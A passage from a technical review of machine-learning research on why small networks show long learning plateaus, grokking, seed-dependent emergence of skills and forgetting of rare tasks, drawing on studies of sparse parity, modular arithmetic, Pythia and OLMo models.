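The bias then compounds. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that splits the switches into k groups with one relevant switch in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. On average, the gradient changes only the relevant weights, and each one grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other groups. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight w grows at the rate w², so w = 1/(1 – t), where t is the fraction of the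 run that has passed. For three groups of 100 switches, these equations give approximately:

| Fraction of the run | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 47.2% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 33.9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but the error has moved by only 0.2 percentage points. A test on 1,000 examples could not reliably detect this change because its sampling error is about 1.6 points. The weights grow smoothly throughout, but the error falls suddenly because a relevant weight has to outweigh 99 irrelevant ones in its group before the answers improve much.

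In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose while the error was still near 50%, and it distinguished networks learning a parity from networks trained on random labels, whose error curves were equally flat. The network's answers during the plateau are still almost pure guesses, so the ability is one it can learn with more training, not one it already has but doesn't express.

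### Width, data, time and luck

Edelman and colleagues derived a minimum cost for learning a parity with noisy gradients. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of steps, τ the size of the error in each gradient and δ a probability of success. If

r · T / (τ² · δ) ≤ ½ × (number of possible subsets),

then for at least one choice of relevant switches, the first T steps are independent of the answer with a probability of at least 1 – δ. The reason is that any one gradient is almost unrelated to most of the possible subsets, so each measurement can test only a few of them. Reducing the gradient error to τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound therefore says that parameters × steps × examples must exceed half the number of subsets times the desired probability of success.

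For 50 switches with three relevant ones, half of the 19,600 subsets is 9,800, and almost any real network exceeds that threshold. Harder puzzles show the trade-off better. With 100 switches and ten relevant ones, there are about 17 trillion subsets. To succeed half the time with 10,000 examples, a network with 1,000 parameters needs at least 430,000 steps by this bound, and one with a million parameters needs at least 430. A network that satisfies the bound may still fail.

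Edelman and colleagues also proved that wide networks can learn from less data. In their construction, each hidden neuron starts out connected to a few randomly chosen switches. If there are 100 switches, four of them relevant, and each neuron starts with 20 connections, about one neuron in 800 will be connected to all four relevant switches. That neuron has to search only 20 switches instead of 100, which in their analysis cuts the number of examples it needs by a factor of about 125. A network with thousands of neurons will almost certainly contain a few such neurons, while a network with ten probably won't.

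They then trained about 200,000 networks, 10 to 100,000 neurons wide, on fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps, even with ordinary starting weights. When the data was barely sufficient, training took many more steps.

This seems to contradict Barak and colleagues, who reject random search and found that extra width soon stops speeding up learning. The results differ because of the data supply. With endless fresh examples, the noise in the gradient averages out over time, and every neuron gradually picks up the same faint signal. Learning is slow because that signal has to compound over many successive steps, and extra neurons mostly repeat the same work. With a fixed dataset, the same accidental patterns return on every pass and never average out. They hide the signal in a typical neuron, and only a neuron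 with lucky initial weights has a signal strong enough to use, so width works as a parallel search for such neurons.

This suggests that longer training can make up for small size only when it brings new examples. A small network trained repeatedly on the same few examples may never learn what a wide one learns from them, unless it is restarted from many random seeds and one happens to succeed. Repeated runs, such as those on attention patterns, make it easier to judge whether this kind of luck matters in language models.

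### Grokking

Networks that train on a fixed set of examples can have another kind of plateau, which lasts long after the training error reaches zero. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered it with modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3. They wrote out the full table for an operation such as division on this clock, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on part of the table and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about its size or order.

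Trained on half of the division table, the network fitted its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of getting the rest right until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Someone who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The change was less sudden than it looks on the usual plot, which has a logarithmic time axis. If the improvement began at step 100,000 and ended near step 1,000,000, it could have been spread over as much as nine-tenths of the run.

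The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the lower limit, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data made the median wait 40–50% longer. Removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions.

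Some operations, including x³ + xy² + y, did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. The division network was only starting to improve at about that point, although the comparison is imperfect because its run used no weight decay and the others did. The failures still don't rule out generalisation with longer training.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of all pairs. The trained network represents each number as an angle at five different frequencies and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. It then scores each possible answer c by adding up five waves of the form cos(w(a + b – c)), one for each frequency w, which all peak together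 only when c is correct.

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure two things. They computed the loss with only those frequencies left in the output, which shows how well the general method works on its own. They also computed the training loss with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Training turned out to have three phases:

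- **Up to epoch 1,400:** the network memorises its examples and makes no use of the five frequencies. An epoch is one pass over the training set.
- **Epochs 1,400 to 9,400:** the general method forms and gradually takes over on the training examples, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
- **Epochs 9,400 to 14,000:** weight decay removes the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly drops.

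So by the end of the second phase, the network contained a working method for addition but still failed the test, because memorised material interfered with the output. This is much closer to a latent ability than anything in the parity runs. But revealing it required editing the output using frequencies that nobody could have known before training finished. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

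According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between a circuit that memorises answers and one that applies a general rule. Memorisation needs larger weights for every extra example, while the weights needed for a general rule don't grow with the number of examples. With enough data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorisation, and weight decay favours it. The theory also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising if it is trained further on too little data. The experiments confirmed this, so longer training can also remove an ability.

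### What sets the length of the delay

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur in a linear model with more adjustable weights than training examples. The examples determine some combinations of weights and leave the others free. The free combinations keep their random starting values, which don't affect predictions on the training examples but make predictions on new ones worse. Only weight decay removes these values, shrinking them by a fixed fraction at each step.

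That fraction is the learning rate times the weight decay. If these are 0.01 and 0.001, shrinking the leftover weights to a tenth of their size takes about 230,000 steps. With ten times the weight decay, it takes about 23,000. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the test error eventually falls below any chosen level, and that a small enough weight decay can make the wait arbitrarily long. So a run with bad test scores, however long, can't show that such a model will never generalise. But during the plateau, this model is only shedding its leftover random weights, and nothing like a hidden algorithm is forming.

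Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply similar reasoning to transformers. If the memorising solution has larger weights than the general one, the delay should be roughly the time that weight decay needs to shrink one to the size of the other:

delay ≈ constant × log(size ratio) / (learning rate × weight decay)

Size here means the sum of the squared weights. In the modular arithmetic experiments, the memorising solution was 7.5 to 28.5 times larger than the generalising one, which implies a delay of a few thousand steps between memorising and generalising at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the learning rate and the weight decay. A formula based on measurements taken when the network memorised the training data predicted the delay with an average error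 of 35%.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, much the same team (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of weight size directly by rescaling the weights after every step to keep their overall size at a chosen level. The networks generalised whatever the level, but each 10% increase in size roughly doubled the time this took. Some runs at high levels seemed never to generalise, but they fitted the same curve, consistent with their having run out of steps.

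This account has exceptions. The paper lists studies in which networks grokked without weight decay, or while their weights were growing. In the delay-law experiments, parity networks showed no delay, yet Barak and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues observed grokking on parity with limited data. The effect of weight size also changed when the network included layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Most language models use some form of normalisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that similar learning curves can have different causes. In the model it analyses, starting weights, signal strength, regularisation and the amount of data all affect the delay.

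The most direct evidence on network size comes from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026), which tested networks with two hidden layers under 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. Their convergence time followed an approximate power law. Doubling the share of the table used for training made learning about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times faster.

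By that formula, a network a quarter as wide needs about 1.45 times as many steps. Each step takes about a sixteenth of the compute, so the narrow network reaches the same point with roughly an eleventh of the total compute. This is what we would expect if small models have latent capabilities, although the estimate rests on three widths and mostly one run per combination. All three widths were large enough to learn the task, so we can't use the formula to estimate a minimum size.

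The data don't support Kataria's further suggestion that networks with too little weight decay will never generalise, however long they train. More than a hundred runs below the proposed threshold generalised anyway, and the rest stopped at 150,000 steps, far short of the million that Power and colleagues needed without any weight decay. But Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation. Rounding errors may explain part of the disagreement. Prieto and colleagues reported in 2025 that, without regularisation, numerical errors in the final step of the calculation can stop learning, and that a more stable version of that step fixes the problem.

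### Many seeds at 12,000 parameters

Most of these studies report a few runs per setting. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) used a transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to train hundreds of times. Ootani counted a run as a success if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen examples.

The hardest task was to compute the last digit of a·b + c·d. When trained on about 8% of the 10,000 possible questions, the network failed in all ten runs. With 20% of the questions it succeeded in four runs out of ten, and with 30% it succeeded in all ten. The failures at 8% were therefore due to too few different examples, not too few parameters.

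Under a strict reading, this doesn't count as learnable with more training, because more passes over the original 8% might not have helped. But a language model that trains for longer normally sees new text, so longer training also widens its coverage.

Breaking the task into parts also helped. Ootani trained one copy of the network on 80 multiplication examples and another on 80 addition examples, then used the two in sequence. With suitable weight decay, the pair succeeded in all ten trials. A single network trained on 160 examples of the whole task failed in all ten, even when the examples included the intermediate steps. Those 160 examples cover 1.6% of the full task, whereas each set of 80 covers 80% of its subtask.

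Weight decay had a narrow useful range. For adding two digits and keeping the last digit of the sum, the success rate was 20% with no weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Yet Nanda and colleagues used 1.0 successfully, and almost all of Kataria's runs at that value generalised. A setting that works for one network can therefore make another look incapable of learning its task.

Chance also affected whether networks learned. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks that differed only in the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how the sums are rounded. In 49 pairs, one network succeeded and the other failed. With one seed, accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and with another it rose from 25% to 100%. The overall success rates were similar, at 74 and 81 out of 300. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip changed the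 outcome in 19 of 100 pairs, again with almost no change in the total. A single failed run of a small network near its threshold is therefore very weak evidence that the network can't learn the task.

In the run that Ootani plots in detail, accuracy on unseen examples followed training accuracy fairly closely, so both plateaued for much of the wait. This resembles abrupt learning more than the long gap between the two that Power and colleagues saw in the classic experiments.

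### From repeated puzzles to mixed text

In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, the network trained on each of about 3,800 examples roughly 10,000 times before it generalised. A language model usually trains on most of its text about once, so it can't spend most of its training with every example already memorised. Grokking in its original form is therefore unlikely to be the normal way it learns. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both still fell sharply after a delay.

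Learning parity from fresh examples is a better comparison because it produces a long plateau without repeated examples. But every parity example concerns the same three or four switches, so each update can build on the last. In mixed text, only a few tokens bear on any rare skill. Updates for everything else come in between and may undo the small early gains the skill depends on, an effect called gradient interference. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent, if any, real language tasks contain parity-like searches.

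Grokking is weaker on natural data, even in small networks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, but it was usually less dramatic than on arithmetic and appeared only in a somewhat unusual set-up. Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in 2025 that the conditions for grokking are rare in practice. Work closer to practice includes experiments that planted tasks in the training text of OLMo models and studies that claim to find grokking during ordinary pretraining.

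The puzzles show that a tiny network can score at chance for most of a run and then master a task with no change to its size or training setup. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that a network has reached its limit. It is equally poor evidence of a hidden ability, because a network trained on random labels produces the same flat line, and researchers could tell the two networks apart only by looking at their weights.

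## Repeated training from different random seeds

Ootani's tiny transformers sometimes learned a task in one run and failed to learn it in another that differed only in how the computer rounded its sums. If chance matters that much in larger networks, a plot with one model per size can't show whether a model must reach a certain size to learn a skill.

Training only one model of each size can make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose the chance that a run learns some skill rises smoothly over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a researcher trains one model of each size. In 57% of such experiments, the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed, so the plot shows a single jump, which may fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In another 41%, at least one model fails where a smaller one succeeds. The researcher would see the smooth rise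 only by training many models of each size from different random seeds.

Few teams can afford to repeat training runs with many random seeds. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens, with one run for most settings and three seeds for only the most important one. Even if ten runs all succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, because at that rate all ten would succeed about one time in twenty.

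### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao and colleagues, in a study first released as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), kept the computation manageable by using very small transformers. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers and 250 of each size to count upwards from one number to another. The addition networks trained on examples of length up to 35 and were tested at length 40, while the counting networks trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60. A network could therefore do well at the training lengths but fail the test if it had not learned a method that works at any length.

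At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score, which is what a single run is most likely to show, jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. But the share of addition runs scoring above 20% rose gradually through the same range, as did the average score of those runs. On the counting task, scores jumped abruptly from one size to the next for one seed but rose almost in a straight line for another.

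At the very bottom of the range, successful addition runs appeared suddenly when the networks went from two layers to three, or from one attention head per layer to two. (An attention head is the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, and a layer can have several working in parallel.) The parameter counts below are estimates from the usual formula of 12 × layers × width², which ignores the embeddings.

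| Layers | Heads per layer | Approximate parameters | Successful addition runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6.3 million | none |
| 3 | 8 | 9.4 million | some |
| 6 | 1 | 0.3 million | none |
| 6 | 2 | 1.2 million | some |

Zhao and colleagues take this threshold to be the minimum capacity for the task. It lies well below the size at which most seeds succeed. The threshold is clearly not a fixed number of parameters, since a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters sometimes learned to add while a two-layer network with five times as many did not.

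It is less certain whether this is a true ceiling. On the counting task, all 250 one-layer networks failed the longer test, which puts the success rate below about 1.2% for such runs. But the counting runs lasted at most 10,000 steps and the addition runs 30,000, and the learning rate fell during training. These experiments can't show whether the networks are unable to represent a general method or would learn one with much more training.

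All-or-nothing scoring did not create the two clusters. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the probability a network gave to the least likely token of each correct answer, averaged over the test questions. They chose the least likely token because errors are rare, and an average over all tokens would hide them. The clusters remained, most clearly for addition, and a similar measure based on loss gave the same result. For counting, the failed runs were more spread out. If all the networks had been improving together, the scores would have formed one cluster that moved upwards with size.

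As the four-layer counting networks got wider, the share of successful runs first fell and then recovered, but the performance of the successful runs kept improving.

A separate experiment tested whether networks learned the right rule for turning English statements into questions, such as "The dog that can't swim can run" into "Can the dog that can't swim run?" The wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb, giving "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The experiment trained networks from 80 seeds per setting on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, scores clustered around 70%, so these networks followed neither rule consistently.

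A network that scores 0% on this test has fully learned a different rule from the one the researchers intended. The training questions never contradict that rule, so training puts little pressure on the network to drop it, even over 600,000 steps. Retraining from a new seed therefore seems more likely to work than training for longer.

### Qwen models with new upper layers

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same clusters in real language models. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have cost too much, so they took existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, and tested it on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They did this 80 times per condition in the main comparison.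 When MMLU-style questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models succeeded consistently.

The general training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster, so a model's average loss may not reflect luck on one skill. The loss on the MMLU questions formed separate clusters, including some that did not appear in the accuracy scores.

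But this is a poor substitute for new pretraining runs. All the copies of a model shared the same lower layers, and so most of what the original had learned. The experiment shows how much luck affects relearning the top of a network. Independent runs could vary more, because their lower layers would differ too, or less, because ordinary pretraining involves nothing like suddenly randomising a layer of a finished model.

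Successful models also scored only about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, so success mostly meant answering with a valid letter. The bigger problem for the question of small models and longer training is that the smaller model trained for two passes over the data and the larger one for five. Zhao and colleagues chose these lengths so that performance on validation questions had settled. But performance also looks settled during a long plateau, and they did not train the failed small models for another three passes.

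### Ten Pythia runs at each size

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten independent Pythia pretraining runs at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens. For the smallest model, that is about 21,000 tokens per parameter, roughly a thousand times the compute-optimal ratio of 20. These runs are therefore already a severe test of overtraining.

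Average scores on ordinary benchmarks were similar across seeds at each model size, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more, but averaging over many questions hides this variation. Two runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

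Baherwani and colleagues therefore tested single prompts. In the copying task, the model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing token. They defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely answer, and confirmed that models did not lose the skill afterwards.

All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy, and only runs at the three smaller sizes failed. Onset times varied widely even among runs of the same size. Larger models also learned three other skills earlier on average: repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people received something. Even small models learned word repetition early, but most runs at around 124 million parameters still could not identify the recipient.

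All ten runs succeeded on one prompt, but only seven solved every prompt when the team tried several copying prompts at 410 million parameters. Within the same run, success began at different points in training for different prompts.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the initial weights, but each PolyPythias seed also changes the order and grouping of the training text. Other 160-million-parameter runs vary one factor at a time. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that at one stage of training, all nine runs with different seeds, data orders or initial weights fell below chance on a task with a repeated name. Random differences between runs evidently affect some parts of training much more than others. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), models trained from three seeds at each of six sizes typically learned hard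 tasks 300 to 3,600 steps apart, but always learned the easy tasks first.

### What changes at the onset

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Baherwani's blog account of the work, describes a 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct token rose suddenly from near zero to about 0.6 when the model began to copy. At the same time, several attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens. One head learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the matching place in the first copy of the string. Together, these two heads let the model find its place in the first copy and read off the next token.

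Baherwani and colleagues transplanted these attention patterns between neighbouring checkpoints to test whether they caused the improvement. Everything else, including the information a head passes on from the tokens it attends to, still came from the older weights. They first tried one head at a time, excluding heads that merely shifted attention to the first token of the prompt, and then combined the 16 patterns with the largest effects. According to the blog, two heads were enough to recover most of the improvement on the copying task.

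By the last checkpoint before the onset, the rest of the network was ready, but the ability was incomplete without patterns that formed later in the same run. The model could therefore learn the ability with more training, but did not already have it in a latent form. The result probably looks somewhat stronger than it is, since the team chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt.

The test provides less evidence about the seeds that failed. Baherwani and colleagues could use it only on runs that eventually succeeded, because a failed run has no later checkpoint with the right attention patterns. A failed run may lack only those patterns, or it may lack much else.

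### Searching for the right pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so the same team built two artificial tasks in which the pattern is known. In the linear-map task, the network receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. Each output is therefore a sparse parity problem, in which attention has to find the right three bits among 560 possible triples. The loss fell in steps, one for each output the network learned, and networks trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

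The task became harder when about half of the bits mattered, which raises the number of possible sets of relevant bits to 12,870 per output. With 32 input bits, the networks almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

In the cellular-automata task, each cell in a row takes a new colour based on its own colour and its neighbours'. The network has to work out from earlier rows which of many rules applies. It always needs to attend to the same three cells, but each increase in row length multiplied the length of the initial plateau by a roughly constant factor. With 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) gives a formula for the plateau in a similar recall task. According to the formula, doubling the number of pairs in the prompt makes the plateau 4.8 times as long.

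Both plateaus vanished when Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions. A linear-map network with eight relevant bits per output then learned the task in under 1,000 steps, whereas without the bonus it had barely begun to learn after 10,000. For cellular automata, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

More heads also helped in both tasks. The team suggests that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, and the blog compares heads to lottery tickets. If the heads searched independently and with equal chances, a network with a quarter as many would take about four times as long on average, which would support the idea that small models are merely slower.

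Architecture also mattered, not just size. On the linear-map task, networks with 8 or 12 layers did not succeed within 10,000 steps, while a one-layer network did. On cellular automata, networks with heads that were too narrow learned more slowly even when they had many heads, perhaps because each head could not hold enough information about the rule. MLP-Mixer, which learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on cellular automata.

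The bonus experiments supply the pattern from outside, so they don't show whether a failing transformer could have represented it on its own. The blog leaves open whether transformers struggle to represent the pattern or only to learn it efficiently. If they struggle only to learn it efficiently, a small model might be able to copy a large model's patterns.

### Late or never

A small Pythia model that still lacks a skill at step 143,000 may need more training or may never learn it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the skill has the same chance of acquiring it at every step, and takes 100,000 steps on average. The share of runs still without the skill at step *t* is then e^(–*t*/100,000), which is 24% at step 143,000, even though every run would eventually acquire it.

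The alternative in the table is that 24% of seeds can never learn the skill and all the others have already done so.

| Total training steps | Still failing if the wait is memoryless | Still failing if 24% never learn |
|---|---|---|
| 143,000 | 24% | 24% |
| 286,000 | 6% | 24% |
| 429,000 | 1.4% | 24% |

The two accounts match at the step where Pythia's training stops but differ by a factor of four after twice as many steps. These numbers illustrate the problem and are not estimates for Pythia.

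Real waits are probably not memoryless. The blog itself rejects the idea of a coin flip at every step, and in sparse parity the starting weights strongly influenced when a network succeeded. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, worked out this influence for a small transformer. Its task was to label an item, and it could either memorise the labels of a fixed set of items or learn to look the label up among the examples in the prompt. With fresh items at every step, they estimated the time to learn the lookup as

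time ≈ *N* · √(2π) · e^(–β₀)

where *N* is the number of examples in the prompt and β₀ is the initial strength of the attention between matching items. If β₀ is lower by 1, the wait is 2.7 times longer. Small differences in the starting weights therefore produce a few very late runs, and about 100 seeds per setting showed the long tail that the formula predicts.

A run that would have succeeded late can also end up never succeeding. When Nguyen and Reddy used a fixed set of items, another part of the network memorised the labels at the same time, which lowered the loss and weakened the pressure to learn the lookup. If memorisation finished first, the network never learned the lookup. With about 9,700 items, some 250 seeds split into those that learned the lookup fairly early and those that never did, with few in between. The network could memorise all of these items, so the outcome depended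 on which part learned faster.

In their theory, all the slow seeds would eventually succeed if given unlimited new items. This suggests that longer training on fresh text could help, but the result depends on details of the data. When every prompt contained equal numbers of examples of the two labels, many more seeds failed, and some got stuck in poor solutions.

The learning-rate schedule can also make runs that would succeed later look like failures. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained a recurrent network with about 78,000 parameters to recall pairs of tokens hidden among noise. When the learning rate fell to its minimum at step 2,000, only 3 of 16 seeds had learned the task by then. When the decline took 4,000 steps, 11 had learned it by step 2,000 and 13 by step 4,000. With a constant learning rate, 8 had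 learned it by step 2,000 and 14 by step 12,000. Most of the seeds that failed under the first schedule could therefore learn the task when the learning rate stayed high for longer.

The failed networks had also stored much of what they needed. In most cases they answered only about 3% of the questions correctly, but a simple decoder trained on their memory recovered 52% of the pairs, compared with 5% when it used the wrong key. Improving how the networks read their memory at test time rescued none of the 12 runs at chance level. As in the Pythia transplants, part of the solution was in place, but the networks still had to learn to use it.

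Pythia's learning rate also declines over the run, so if a model has not learned to copy by step 100,000, its weights change less and less after that. The length of the run also matters. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to copy after 11 billion tokens. It passed the threshold on the hardest test, which required producing new combinations, only after about 3.6 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as in a whole Pythia run.

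There are also signs that more steps might not help the smallest Pythia models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark scores fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and fell most in the smallest models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five seeds at each size. Late in training, the seeds' predictions slowly became more alike in the larger models but not in the smallest, where they ended up about as different as they had been at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that stable predictions may require a certain model size, although their comparison also stops before step 143,000.

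To find out which seeds are late, researchers would have to train the failed ones several times as long, on fresh text and with a learning rate that declines correspondingly later. The original training text is no longer available, so this would probably mean starting new runs on other text, with a comparison group that stops at 143,000 steps. They should record when each run learns the skill and treat the remaining runs as unfinished, as medical studies do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. If the share of failures keeps falling, those seeds were late. If it levels off while new seeds keep succeeding at the usual rate, the old ones are stuck, though a longer run could still show otherwise.

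The extra compute would be manageable. The compute for one 410-million-parameter run could train a 70-million-parameter model for almost six times as many steps. In the illustration above, if two failed seeds each trained for another 150,000 steps, there would be only a 5% chance that both would fail again.

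## Pretraining with planted or withheld material

When a small Pythia model fails to learn to copy, nobody knows how much of its training text could have taught it to, because examples of real skills take too many forms to count. If a model answers questions correctly after a little fine-tuning, it may have learned how during the fine-tuning, or it may have had the skill since pretraining.

Controlling the training text helps with both problems. Researchers can plant an invented task in the text at a known frequency and see how the outcome depends on that frequency and on model size. They can also keep a whole subject out of the text. If the model later shows ability in that subject, it can't have learned it directly from pretraining.

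### Which features a narrow network keeps

Huang and colleagues base their explanation on a network simple enough to analyse with algebra. It receives a list of random numbers and the name of a task. For each task, the network must compute several features of the list, each a particular weighted sum of the numbers. A feature's strength is the error on the task that results from leaving it out. All tasks share one layer of N neurons and no two tasks use the same features, so the network can keep only N features in total.

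They proved that the loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the examples and a rare task 10%, and each task has three features, with strengths of 10, 2 and 0.5.

| Feature | Strength | Utility, common task | Utility, rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 1 |
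| Second | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A network with two neurons keeps the features with utilities of 9 and 1.8. Both belong to the common task, so the network learns nothing about the rare one. A third neuron would represent the rare task's first feature and remove 80% of the error on that task.

The two-neuron network is large enough to learn the rare task, since it could remove 96% of the error if trained on that task alone. In the mixture, learning the rare task would mean giving up the common task's second feature, which would raise the average loss from 1.7 to 2.5. Longer training can't help, because this network reaches its lowest average loss on this data by ignoring the rare task.

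More examples of the rare task can help. If the rare task made up over a sixth of the data, its first feature would rank above the common task's second, and two neurons would be enough to learn the first feature of each task. But the error left on the common task would rise from 4% to 20% of its starting value.

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking on mixtures of 32 tasks, with fresh examples at every step. The final losses closely matched the predictions, and wider networks learned rarer tasks, down to one that made up 0.25% of the examples. When the tasks also varied in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order. Some features of the rarest task ranked above minor features of more common tasks, as the formula implies.

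They also extended training from 100,000 to a million steps for networks of six widths, between 8 and 256 neurons. By step 100,000, the networks had almost no error on tasks that fit within their capacity. On the other tasks, error stayed near that of always predicting the average and showed no sign of improving. The learning rate fell with the square root of the step count, so the extra 900,000 steps allowed only about twice as much total adjustment as the first 100,000. That matters little here, because the theorem predicts the same result for any length of training. But the tasks are linear and don't involve the kind of search that sparse parity requires, so the experiment can't rule out late success on such problems.

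### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes where training should end up. To explain how a narrow network loses what it learns about a rare task, Huang and colleagues derived a limit on how hard the common tasks can push the weights at any step:

size of the push ≤ 2 × √(λ × δ)

Here δ is the part of the common tasks that the network hasn't yet captured, and λ is the highest utility among their features. If δ falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10. A wide network captures nearly everything in the common tasks, and they then hardly change its weights. In a narrow network, δ never gets small, so the common tasks keep changing weights that the rare task needs.

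The simplest case has one neuron and two tasks, one common and one rare. The neuron's setting is an angle, which is zero when it serves only the common task and 90 degrees when it serves only the rare one. A rare example increases the angle slightly, and each common example then shrinks it. After G common examples, a small angle has shrunk to e^(–2ηG) of its size, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, 82% of the increase remains after 10 common examples, 14% after 100, and practically none after 1,000. With two neurons, each can learn a different task, and the conflict disappears.

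This account predicts that the spacing of rare examples matters even when their total number doesn't change. Huang and colleagues tested it by withholding the rarest task, about 6 in every 10,000 examples, for a set number of steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch. That batch of 512 examples contained about 20 rare ones after a gap of 64 steps and almost 400 after a gap of 1,280.

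Narrow networks learned some of the rare task at each of these batches but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve from one batch to the next. Longer gaps between batches hurt at every width, but far more in narrow networks. Since the utility formula does not include spacing, this is separate evidence that forgetting is a factor.

A small network can therefore fail to learn a task because other tasks make better use of its limited capacity, or because it forgets what it learned from each example before it sees the next. In this model, training for longer solves neither problem because it doesn't change how often the task appears or the usual gap between examples.

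### Two invented tasks in OLMo's training text

The same team then planted two tasks in the pretraining text of OLMo language models. They picked 100 ordinary tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and must predict a third token that shows whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means yes. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, starting again from 0 after 99.

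Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half appeared in training and the rest formed the test set, so a model could pass only by working out the hidden numbering or something equivalent.

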